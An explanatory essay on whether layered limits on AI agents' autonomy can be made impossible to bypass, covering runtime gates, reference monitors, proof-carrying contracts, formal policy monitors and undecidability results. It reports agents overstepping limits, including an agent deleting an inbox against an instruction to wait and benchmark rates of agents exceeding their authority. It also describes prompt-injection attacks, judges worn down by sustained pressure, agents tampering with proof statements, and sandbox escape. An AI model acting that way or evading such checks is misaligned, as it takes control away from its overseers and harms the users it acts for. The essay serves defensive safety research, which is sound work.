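# Can Layered Rules on AI Autonomy Be Made Impossible to Bypass?

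## What the limits are and what "impossible to bypass" can mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, moving money or editing a file, and other software carries them out. The model requests each action by calling a tool, a piece of software, and supplying details such as a recipient and an amount. An autonomy limit is a rule on what the agent may do without further human permission. For instance, a shop might let its agent issue refunds up to a fixed sum and require a manager's approval for larger ones.

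People can govern an AI agent's autonomy when they can limit it in advance, observe the agent while it works, and stop it. Designers often try to secure this by layering several limits and checks, and some describe the result as impossible to bypass. An agent bypasses a limit whenever it produces an effect that the limit exists to prevent, whether or not it intends to. For example, an agent that makes a payment that the limit prohibits has bypassed the limit, even if a fraudster tricked it or it lost track of its instructions.

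### An assistant with three rules

A small example from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of which rules a runtime check can uphold, makes these terms concrete. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one for email and one for bank transfers, under three rules:

- It must never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day (say $500).
- It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
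- Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

A gate is a component that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. The timing matters because a sent email can't be recalled and a completed transfer is hard to reverse. Every gate relies on an evaluator to decide whether an action complies. The evaluator may be a rule engine, a proof checker, a second language model acting as judge, or a person.

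The evaluator needs only arithmetic to check the payment cap. It keeps a running total for each recipient and each day, adds the proposed amount, and compares the sum with $500. If $300 has already gone to the user's landlord today, another $200 is allowed but another $250 is not. Ray adds the condition that a trusted clock determines when a new day begins. The revocation rule is simpler because the gate has to store only one fact.

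Arithmetic can't determine whether an email contains personal data, so a rule that depends on this needs a detector, an evaluator that infers violations from imperfect signs. A detector typically gives each message a score and blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of real violations it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of compliant actions it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

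### Rules in the instructions and rules outside the model

The easiest place to put the three rules is in the model's instructions, the text that a developer or user gives the model before it starts work. The model usually follows these instructions, but no mechanism forces it to.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted the whole inbox, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and no attacker was involved in the failure. According to Yue, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the automatic shortening of a conversation that has grown too long for the model. She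 said the shortened version no longer contained her instruction to wait.

Controlled tests give some idea of how often agents break rules like these. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used rules much like the payment cap, including a ceiling on each transfer, and requests designed to draw the agent into breaking them. A frontier model that wasn't shown the rules broke them in over 98% of these episodes. With the rules in its instructions, it broke them in 13% to 15% of episodes, and it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents limits in ordinary language and left the forbidden actions technically possible. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and in more than 10% of runs for every one of the 24 combinations of model, settings and software. More reasoning effort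 made almost no difference. Everyday pressures in the task led to more violations (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%).

Sometimes the model cannot comply because it lacks the facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents whose instructions contained an organisation's general rules but not the details needed to apply them, as if the email assistant knew that an approved list existed but could not see it. Including these rules reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. All these rates come from scenarios built to provoke violations, so they overstate how often an ordinary user would encounter one. They still show that written instructions prevent many violations but also let many through.

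The alternative is to enforce the rule outside the model, at a gate that the model's text cannot override. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) translated written company policies into fixed checks on each tool call and tested them on simulated customer service. The model had the policy in its instructions both with and without the checks. Among calls that changed a booking or an order, the checks reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The improvement is smaller, though still large, under a more lenient reading of the clause on when the agent must ask for confirmation.

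The failures that remain after adding a gate differ in kind from those that remain after improving the instructions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) states that a stronger model may break a rule less often, whereas a fixed gate blocks a known forbidden step every time the gate fires. It limits this claim to policies that the gate can decide from the system's recorded state. Placing a check outside the model also doesn't guarantee that it works well. One specialised guard model that Shang and colleagues tested let violations through in 28% to 33% of episodes, roughly twice the rate of the agent that had the rules in its instructions.

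Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) do not accept that rules are better enforced from outside the model. In *Think Before You Act*, they insert four levels of rules into the model's instructions and require it to reason through them before every consequential action. They draw on organisational psychology, where rules people have internalised hold up better than rules that depend on surveillance. But their evaluation covers four scenarios from one supply-chain system, and they concede that rules embedded in a model's reasoning "cannot guarantee deterministic compliance outcomes". An unbypassable limit requires that guarantee, so internal rules can support such a limit but cannot supply it alone.

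### The Asimov Safety Architecture

*The Asimov Safety Architecture for Autonomous AI Agents* (Baysal, 2026) is one example of a layered design. It is an informational Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft expired on 28 September 2026. Its name comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics.

The word "layer" has two senses in this field, and the design contains both. A layer of defence is one of several barriers that an action has to get past. Baysal specifies two, both gates. A priority layer is a rank that determines which rule wins in a conflict. The design has four, and the assistant's three rules fit into them roughly as follows.

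| Priority layer | Typical rules | Rule from the assistant example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Base laws | Protect the system; obey the operator's ground rules; never alter the safety configuration | Nothing sent after access is revoked |
| 2. Security | Never reveal credentials; never send data to unauthorised destinations | No personal data to unapproved recipients |
| 3. Operational | Use only authorised tools; never impersonate anyone; respect budgets | Daily payment cap |
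| 4. Behavioural | Be helpful and honest; explain refusals | None |

When the main model proposes an action, Gate 1 compares it with a denylist, a fixed list of patterns known to be dangerous, and blocks any match. Actions that don't match go to Gate 2, a separate language model that acts as judge. The judge receives only the proposed action and the ground rules. If either gate breaks down or returns an error, the action does not go ahead, which engineers call failing closed.

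Baysal keeps the conversation from the judge because, when one model had both jobs in testing, sustained pressure led it to permit by the fifteenth turn actions it had refused at the third. A judge with no memory has no accumulated conversation to exploit. Baysal offers the test result as the reason for the design, not as a formal study.

In the payments example, that choice means the judge can't enforce a daily limit by itself. If it sees only "transfer $250 to the landlord", it can't account for the $300 that went out this morning, and neither can a list of forbidden patterns. The operator would have to add a gate with a counter, which the draft allows, or have another trusted component supply the running total.

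The procedure in the draft also doesn't match its stated conflict rule. Baysal writes that the lower-numbered layer always prevails, but the procedure checks the layers in order and blocks the action at the first rule that forbids it. If one layer permits the action, the procedure moves on to the next, so an action passes only if no rule in any layer forbids it. The ranking determines which reason goes into the log but never changes the verdict. This is safer than the rule Baysal describes.

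Baysal does not present the scheme as impossible to bypass. The denylist misses everything not on it, the judge will sometimes approve a harmful action that looks harmless, and the operator, whom the design trusts completely, can weaken the rules. Baysal claims that two different kinds of gate cover more than either one alone, and that people must manage the remaining risk.

### Three readings of "cannot be bypassed"

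Other designers claim more, and how much more depends on how one reads the words. Take the payment cap.

In the absolute sense, "impossible to bypass" means that the assistant can never move more than $500 to one recipient in a day, whatever happens. The limit would have to hold even if the bank's software fails, an engineer mistypes the cap, or a thief steals the server. No gate controls all of these, and none of the designs described here is claimed to.

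With its assumptions listed, the claim is a conditional statement, which can be proved mathematically. If every transfer passes through the gate, the clock and running totals are correct, and nobody has altered the gate's code, then no recipient's daily total exceeds $500. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) use "unbreakable" in this sense in *Governable AI*. They assume that the AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices, that attacks come only through software and networks, and that humans can write rules sufficient for the foreseeable dangers. They treat the last of these as a premise because, in their view, whether the rules are complete is not a technical question. Even if it isn't, the user's money depends on the answer. A gate could enforce the $500 cap perfectly and still let the assistant pay $500 to each of fifty strangers, a total of $25,000.

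The third reading allows for failure at a stated probability, such as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a payment breaks the cap. Such a claim needs a stated unit and setting. At 200 payments a day, one failure per 10,000 payments means a breach about every 50 days, while one failure per 10,000 days would worry almost nobody. The source of the risk also varies by rule. The cap relies on arithmetic, which has no miss rate, so its failures would come from faults such as a database that restores yesterday's totals after a crash. For the personal-data rule, most of the risk would probably come from the detector's misses.

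Ray makes much the same distinction between the second and third readings, and uses "certified" only for exact enforcement when the evaluator's inputs are assumed to be correct, or for a statistical bound under explicit assumptions. A useless gate can easily meet either standard, since one that blocks every transfer never breaches a cap. Ray therefore also requires an effective gate to leave compliant behaviour untouched.

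### The reference monitor

The second reading has a classic engineering form, which dates from the era of shared mainframes. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances use one computer when some of them might be hostile programmers. The operating systems of the day ran to 100,000 instructions or more, much of it exempt from the memory checks that restrained ordinary programs, and Anderson judged it virtually impossible to validate so much code. The proposed remedy was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against what the user is authorised to do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

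- It must be tamper proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct.

For the payment cap, the first requirement means that the assistant cannot edit the cap, the totals or the gate's code. The third is easy to meet because the program only has to add and compare numbers. But nobody can yet analyse a language model thoroughly enough to show that it always judges correctly, so a gate that depends on one as a judge does not meet Anderson's standard, even if its builders have placed it well.

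The second requirement, known as complete mediation, is that every path to a protected effect passes through the gate. This is hard to establish because it concerns everything around the gate. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, define the execution boundary as the last point at which a system can still deny an action before it has an outside effect. They note that whether every path crosses that boundary depends on the deployment, and their specification does not establish it. The guarantee also rests on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for it to hold. For the cap, this includes the clock, the database of totals and the operating system underneath them, as well as the few lines of code that do the sum.

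Rule systems fail in three main ways, and the assistant is exposed to each:

- **Coverage gap.** The gate never sees the action, or the rules never mention the harm, as when the assistant pays through a shopping site where the user's card is on file and the gate watches only bank transfers.
- **Compromise of the evaluator.** Something corrupts the component that decides, as when text in an incoming email sways the model that judges whether a reply may go out.
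- **Reliance on detection.** The evaluator works as its designers built it and still misses a violation, as when a medical detail in an unusual phrasing scores below the threshold and goes to a stranger.

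## The case that limits can be unbreakable under stated assumptions

The view that limits can be impossible to bypass under stated assumptions has serious defenders. Nobody can predict everything a language model will propose, but a proof can cover every possible proposal. If a gate checks each proposal before it takes effect, and someone proves that no sequence of proposals can get a forbidden effect past the gate, that result holds regardless of the model's skill, motives or mistakes. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) states the point most strongly: no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem or "do what is provably impossible".

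A proof about the gate still holds when the model is replaced, because it doesn't refer to any particular model. Testing can't give this kind of assurance, because a test result describes one model under one set of attacks, and a new model or a cleverer attacker can invalidate it. How useful the proof is depends on which rules a gate can enforce this way and on what has to be true of everything around the gate.

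### Which rules a gate can enforce

A requirement is a safety property if every violation of it shows up in some finite stretch of behaviour. ("Safety" is a technical term here and implies nothing about harm.) The payment cap is a safety property. If the assistant breaks it, a particular transfer took the day's total over $500, and nothing afterwards can undo the breach. Computer scientists call the record up to and including that transfer a bad prefix, meaning a beginning that no continuation can make compliant. A good prefix is one that could still turn out compliant.

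A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something eventually happen, such as the assistant replying to every customer. No finite record can prove a violation, because however long a customer has waited, the reply might still come.

The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that this distinction limits execution monitoring, in which a mechanism watches a program run and stops it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism can use only what has happened so far, so it can enforce only safety properties, whose violations have to be visible in some initial part of the execution, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi explain in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026).

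An agent's gate differs a little from Schneider's monitors. It refuses single actions and lets the agent carry on, and its rules mention data, such as recipients and amounts, that can take endlessly many values. Ray proves a version of the result for this setting. It makes two demands of a gate:

- The gate must be sound: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that go through comply with the rule.
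- The gate must be transparent: if everything the agent proposes complies, all of it goes through unaltered.

Ray proves that a gate can meet both demands exactly when the rule is a safety property, at least some behaviour satisfies it, and the gate's own machinery can recognise the good prefixes. That machinery is limited to a finite set of states, a few memory slots, and counters that the gate can keep separately for each recipient. For a gate that may run any program, recognising the good prefixes means that the program can always compute whether a given record is still good.

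One half of the proof constructs the gate from a procedure that determines whether a record of actions is still good. The gate runs this procedure on the actions it has already allowed plus the proposed one, and blocks the proposed action if the resulting record would be bad. A blocked action has no effect, so the record of what actually happened stays good. A safety property can fail only through a bad prefix, which the gate never allows, so the gate is sound. It is also transparent, because every prefix of a compliant sequence is good and the gate therefore blocks none of its actions.

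The other half shows that gates can enforce no other rules. Suppose a gate enforced a rule that is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence of actions would break the rule even though every finite beginning of it could still be continued in a compliant way. If an agent proposes that sequence one action at a time, the gate's inputs at each step are the same as those from an agent that goes on to comply. Transparency requires the gate to let the compliant agent through, so it must allow each action of the forbidden sequence too. A gate that decides partly at random can't enforce such a rule either. An enforcing gate also provides a way to recognise good prefixes, because when it is run on a finite record, it blocks an action exactly when the record is bad.

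Ray makes a slip in this second half. The argument requires a sound gate's complete output to satisfy the rule, but the paper's formal definition counts only violations that a finite record reveals, and the endless sequence contains none. Taken literally, the definition means that a gate that allows everything enforces any rule that has no bad prefixes. The argument works under the ordinary meaning of soundness, which Ray uses elsewhere in the paper. The slip does not affect the construction in the first half, and the payment cap needs only that half.

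The theorem also assumes that the answers to factual questions are correct, so it covers the assistant's rule on personal data only if the gate always has the correct answer on whether an email contains such data.

### The payment cap, step by step

The running totals that the gate keeps for the cap are counters of this kind, and each starts at zero. For a proposed transfer of v to recipient k on day w, the gate tests whether

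spent(k, w) + v ≤ 500.

If so, it adds v to that counter and releases the transfer. If not, it blocks the transfer and leaves the counter alone. A short run looks like this:

| Proposal | Counter before | New total if allowed | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $180 to the plumber | $0 | $180 | Allow | $180 |
| Monday, $400 to the plumber | $180 | $580 | Block | $180 |
| Monday, $500 to the dentist | $0 | $500 | Allow | $500 |
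| Monday, $320 to the plumber | $180 | $500 | Allow | $500 |
| Monday, $1 to the plumber | $500 | $501 | Block | $500 |
| Tuesday, $400 to the plumber | $0 | $400 | Allow | $400 |

Under this gate, no sequence of proposals can push a counter over the cap. Suppose every counter is within the cap when a proposal arrives. If the gate blocks the proposal, no counter changes. If the gate allows it, exactly one counter changes, and the gate has already checked that its new value is at most $500. Either way, every counter is still within the cap. Since all the counters start at zero, they stay within the cap after any number of proposals.

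The argument holds however the agent chooses its proposals. The sum is the same even if the agent splits a payment into a thousand pieces, has read the gate's source code, or is far better at arithmetic than the people who wrote that code.

The argument relies on a trusted clock and three other assumptions. Amounts are never negative, so a counter never falls. The gate finishes testing and updating for one transfer before it starts on the next. Each recipient has only one counter a day, which is harder to ensure if one person can hold several accounts. Under these assumptions, the cap holds by simple arithmetic. Ray also shows that caps of this sort belong to a class of rules that software can fully analyse before deployment, although in richer rule languages even whether a rule can ever fire may be undecidable.

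### "Every payment is eventually confirmed"

Ray gives an example of a rule that no such gate can enforce: a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to respond at once. If it blocks the payment, it has interfered with an agent that was about to pay and then confirm, so it isn't transparent. If it allows the payment, the money is gone, and the agent may never send the confirmation. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help, because that also alters what a compliant agent proposed.

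The impossibility depends on the payment being irreversible from the moment of the decision. Earlier theorists had shown that a monitor can enforce the rule if it can hold an action back and release it later. Such a monitor keeps the payment until the confirmation arrives, and never pays if none does. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for coding agents built on this principle. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, with the monitor at the machine's boundary. When the monitor can't tell from its policy whether a file change is acceptable, it applies the change to a copy that only the agent can read, and the agent carries on working. It can also hold some network requests. The monitor later commits or discards what it has held, and by then the agent's behaviour may have shown what the change was for.

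A request can be held only until the agent needs the answer to continue. The monitor must then decide whether to send the request. Likewise, a shop assistant can't hold back a payment if the seller won't confirm until the money arrives.

### A contract that demands a proof

So far the gate has done all the reasoning itself, so it can enforce only rules that it can decide on the spot. Ciliberto and colleagues divide this work differently, using an idea from proof-carrying code. In that technique, which dates from the 1990s, a program comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof before running it. In their design, every tool call an agent makes must carry such a proof. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents at stake and carries out the calls.

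Their running example is a travel contract. A family hires a travel agency's agent, which it can't inspect, to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Three clauses must hold at every instant:

- Total commitments, including fees, stay within €2,000.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock also holds a €300 fee. It pays the agency without asking the family again once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

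Suppose the agent asks to book the Hotel Aurora for the first night at €900. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, the agent supplies the proof, and a small program checks it. The program here is the core of Lean, a widely used system for writing and checking formal proofs. If the proof fails, the booking doesn't happen. The agent gets an error message and may try again.

Leaving aside an allowance for delay, the statement has this form:

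for every state s with View(s) = v and C(s): some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C(s′).

Here v is what the agent can observe, C stands for the clauses, i is the content of the call, and D is a model of the tool that lists every state the call might lead to, including states partway through the call. The formula means that the clauses will hold regardless of the things the agent can't observe and how the outside world responds. It also requires that some s′ exists, because otherwise a call that the model doesn't cover would have no outcomes, and "every outcome complies" would be true by default.

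The proof for the Aurora is routine. The agent has committed nothing so far, €900 is within €2,000, the recorded rating is 8, and the booking doesn't touch the passport. Writing and checking a proof takes time, so the full statement must also cover changes that occur while the Airlock takes a stated number of further steps.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the rejections with an agent that isn't loyal to the family. It first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency commission and which nobody has rated. The attempt fails because the statement it must prove is false, so no proof exists. A rating then comes back as 5, and a request for a second opinion returns the same recorded 5. Next, the agent receives a fraudulent email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to a new address. The Airlock rejects the call because the address isn't the consulate's.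 It also rejects the agent's attempt to claim its fee while the visa is still pending. The Airlock never detects the commission or the fraud in the email, and it doesn't need to do so to reject the calls.

The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, which matters because an agent that wrote its own could prove something true but irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents tampered with the meaning of statements in a proof-submission system.

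To show the advantage of requiring a proof, Ciliberto and colleagues compare the contract with a fixed limit of €600 a night, which keeps three nights within budget but forbids an affordable plan of €900, €500 and €500. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage, since a running total like the one for the payment cap would allow that plan too. The real advantage is with clauses whose truth takes an argument to establish, where no program could decide every case but a checker can still verify the proof of a particular one. The drawback is that an agent that can't find a proof can't act, even when the action would have been harmless. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework and checked its proofs in Lean, but they have not yet measured how often working agents would find the proofs in time, or what resources that would take.

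### What the guarantee rests on

Their main theorem is that, whichever agent does the work and whatever requests and proofs it sends, the parties really do have the protection they specified, with no gap between the contract's start and its close. It has seven assumptions:

1. The proof checker is sound, so it accepts only proofs of true statements.
2. The model of each tool covers everything that can happen to the relevant state while the tool runs, including changes that other people cause. A booking fee missing from the model would break this.
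3. The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract only in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls, by waiting, correcting something or closing the contract.
4. The Airlock runs as specified. In particular, an accepted proof authorises one run of exactly the call it is about.
5. The recorded state remains a true description of the world.
6. Whenever the record satisfies the clauses and describes the world truly, the parties have the protection they specified.
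7. The agent is isolated, so it can affect the protected system only through requests that the Airlock carries out.

None of these concerns what the agent intends or how clever it is. Isolation makes that possible. If the agent has no other route to the money or the passport, engineers can study each tool as though no agent were running, and their conclusions hold for any agent. The agency can therefore upgrade its model without a new argument that the family is protected.

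This is the strongest form of the position, but the agent's capability still matters. A more capable agent can't make a false statement provable, but it may be better at escaping a sandbox, and the theorem no longer applies once it escapes. The proof checker can be tiny (Tegmark and Omohundro mention one of 300 lines that can verify proofs across mainstream mathematics), which goes a long way towards meeting Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to verify. But the trusted computing base also includes the Airlock, the tools and the machine they run on, which are considerably larger.

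The link between record and world needs the most care in practice. The proof about the payment cap established that a counter never passes $500. It established nothing about money. Ciliberto and colleagues close the gap with a ledger and a payment provider that can issue instructions with a spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. The Airlock first enters the maximum amount in the ledger, and only then asks the provider to issue the instruction. If the request fails and the Airlock repeats it, it reuses the same identifier, so the provider doesn't issue a second one. For each instruction, then,

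amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount reserved in the ledger.

Across all instructions, the total charged can't exceed the total reserved, and the contract keeps the total reserved within the budget. The first inequality depends on the provider honouring its own limits. The second depends on the order in which the Airlock works and on nobody else holding the payment credentials. A ledger that recorded spending only when receipts came in would fail, because the provider could still charge money that the ledger hadn't yet counted.

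Other facts are harder to verify. An authentic confirmation proves that the hotel sent it, but the hotel could still fail to provide the room. The hotel's rating comes from a model and a prompt that both sides fix at signing, and both agree to accept that rating as true. The guarantee is therefore only that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of 7 or more, and a hotel with that rating may not be decent.

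The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the family gets its trip, which would be a liveness property. A deadline is different, because a finite record shows whether the contract was still open after day 30. A gate that could only refuse requests couldn't enforce the deadline, since refusing requests doesn't close a contract. The Airlock meets the deadline because it can act on its own and starts the refund while there is still time.

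### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to show a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that three components together can produce one. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. The travel contract is a small example of this approach, with the models of the tools as the world model, the clauses as the specification, and the proof checker as the verifier.

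Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a certificate an absolute proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that converges on the right value with more computation. They are stricter about the world model, which should cover all the future effects that matter to the specification and, where it can't be exact, err on the side of including too much.

Their case against relying on tests is partly historical. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its precautions within a day. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The bridge figures support theory in general more than formal proof, since engineers calculate loads and add a margin rather than prove that a bridge will stand in all circumstances.

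Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the checks into physical equipment. Chips would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesis machines would need a proof of safety before they operated. The plan relies on AI to find the proofs, because people are too slow. In 2023 they were betting that AI would keep getting better at this, and it has. AI systems now find formal proofs at scale, and Ciliberto and colleagues count on them to do so.

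Besides finding proofs, developers have to specify rules formally and model the world those rules apply to, and both can be difficult. A rule that a system must never take an action that could plausibly harm a human requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge are not easy to give in general. The world model for a travel budget is a ledger plus a promise from a payment company, while the model for an AI system that designs drugs would have to include the human body. Critics doubt that anyone can build models like the latter, and Guaranteed Safe AI remains a research programme at that scale.

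### A working system

At the scale of office software, gates of this kind already run. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built one called FORGE. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from given ones and always reaches an answer when the facts are finite in number. One of their rules reads:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

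FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside the organisation if untrusted material influenced the action and the action carries sensitive data. Neither condition can be seen from the action alone, so FORGE keeps a graph of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, linking each item to everything it may depend on. If the agent reads a vendor's document, opens a confidential file, and then proposes an email to an outsider, FORGE can trace the email back to both. FORGE suspends each proposed action while it collects the relevant facts and applies the rules, then releases or blocks the action. If one rule denies an action and another permits it, FORGE blocks it. Extra links in the graph cause unnecessary blocking, and a missing link can hide a violation.

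FORGE's guarantee, like the others, is conditional. If the rules imply a denial, the action never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues don't guarantee that the rules express what the user wanted.

In a small test, a document contained planted instructions to send top-secret data to an outside address. An agent with a written warning against such leaks sent the data in all five trials, but never did so with FORGE. In a drug-safety application, agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before querying a government database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They still got all 15 answers right with FORGE, because a blocked agent was told what was missing, asked for approval and tried again. In simulated airline customer service, success rates rose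 from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE. The check typically took less than a thousandth of a second.

The largest test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect it. Each set-up below ran five times through 949 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks. In every set-up, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

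| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With a filter on which tools the agent may use | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| With FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| With FORGE, rules on where each detail came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The attacks that still succeeded don't contradict the guarantee. The benchmark counts some attacks as successes even when FORGE blocked them. Once Palumbo and colleagues remove those, 0.3% remain under the strict rules and 0.2% under the others. All the remaining successes were in the agent's final written answer, which FORGE wasn't set up to check.

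The last column shows that these policies also block ordinary tasks. The strict rules forbid consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's context, which is nearly always the case for an assistant that has just read an incoming email. The other FORGE policy checks whether the user requested the effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source, but it still prevents the agent from completing about a fifth of the ordinary tasks. Ray's transparency condition doesn't solve this problem, because it only ensures that the gate allows whatever the rules allow. If the rules forbid actions the user's task requires, even a perfect gate will block them.

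Hempel and colleagues recovered much of that usefulness but gave up some certainty. On the same benchmark, though with a different set-up, their monitor cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did undefended. The monitor sends doubtful cases to a language model or a person for a decision. With a version that instead refused everything its policy didn't approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that no effect leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully hostile. This holds if the monitored channels are the only ways out, the company that runs the model isn't working with the attacker, and the host and monitor work correctly. They do not guarantee that the monitor releases only the right effects.

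## The case that no set of rules can be complete

The gates described so far judge one action at a time, such as a transfer of $250, but agents also write programs and ask to run them. To approve a program in advance, a gate has to work out from the code everything the program might do, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. Several recent papers apply that fact to AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses results of this kind to argue that solving narrow problems under restricted conditions does not establish any general guarantee.

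### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that adds two numbers, but one that keeps counting upwards runs forever. The halting problem is to determine, from a program's code and input, whether it will stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case.

Suppose a program D could determine whether any program would eventually stop on a given input. Anyone could then use D to write a second program, G. When G receives a program's code, it uses D to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. G then runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G receives its own code, D's output is therefore wrong either way, because G runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. So no such D exists.

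A question is decidable if some program always reaches the right yes-or-no answer, and undecidable otherwise. The halting problem is undecidable, but if a program does stop, running it will eventually confirm that. No procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. If one existed, running it alongside the program being tested would solve the halting problem, because eventually either the program would stop or the procedure would confirm that it never will.

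### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this result to almost any question about what programs do. Any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, and that some programs have and others lack, is undecidable. For example, a text search can determine whether a program's code contains the word "transfer", but no general procedure can determine whether the program will ever make a transfer, because that depends on its behaviour.

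Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without returning anything. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, therefore prove a version for actions. They consider a policy that permits the silent program, which never does anything visible, and forbids some other program q. For any computation M, one can write a program that first runs M without acting and then, if M stops, behaves like q. The policy forbids this program if M stops and permits it if M never stops, because it then behaves exactly like the silent program. A gate that always judged such programs correctly would solve the halting problem. If the policy forbids the silent program instead, the same argument works with the verdicts swapped.

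McCann (2026) applies this result to AI agents in *The Two Boundaries*. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's effects comply with a policy, because compliance is a property of the program's behaviour. The only exceptions are policies that allow everything or forbid everything.

### A gate with two rulebooks

Rice's theorem leaves open whether a gate could at least recognise all the good programs, or all the bad ones, given unlimited time. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) answers that question. In its model, an assistant submits programs, and a gate reads their code and applies two rulebooks, one for permitting programs and one for forbidding them. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, the certificate that a program performs a forbidden operation might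 be the number of steps after which it does so, which a checker can verify by running the program for that many steps. Certificates can be any length, and the search for one may never end.

Pérez-Acle considers three rules and calls the forbidden operation "opening the safe". For each rule, the table shows whether every program that breaks it, or every program that complies, could have a certificate without any wrong verdicts.

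| Rule | All violations? | All compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The proof for the first rule uses a program that runs some computation and opens the safe only if the computation finishes. The program is therefore safe exactly when the computation runs forever. Suppose the permitting rulebook had a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one. Then searching for certificates would eventually confirm that any computation that runs forever does so, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program must therefore leave out some safe ones. Violations are easier to prove, because a program that opens the safe can be run until it does.

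One such program needs only a few lines of code. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote, states that no such number exists. Nobody knows of a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no practical test run would reveal a problem, but certifying that the program never opens the safe would mean proving the conjecture.

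Confidentiality fails on both sides. A program that publishes its secret only after solving a puzzle complies exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so compliance can't always be confirmed. Another program publishes a zero immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1 it publishes the zero only after solving the puzzle. This one leaks exactly when the puzzle has no solution, because one version then stays silent forever. An observer can't tell a version that will never publish from one that is merely slow. (Pérez-Acle's observer sees what a program publishes but not when.)

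Observation also cannot prove whether a system is responsive. Responsiveness is a liveness property, which requires only that each request be answered eventually, so no finite wait proves a violation. Any number of answered requests also fails to prove compliance, since the next one might go unanswered.

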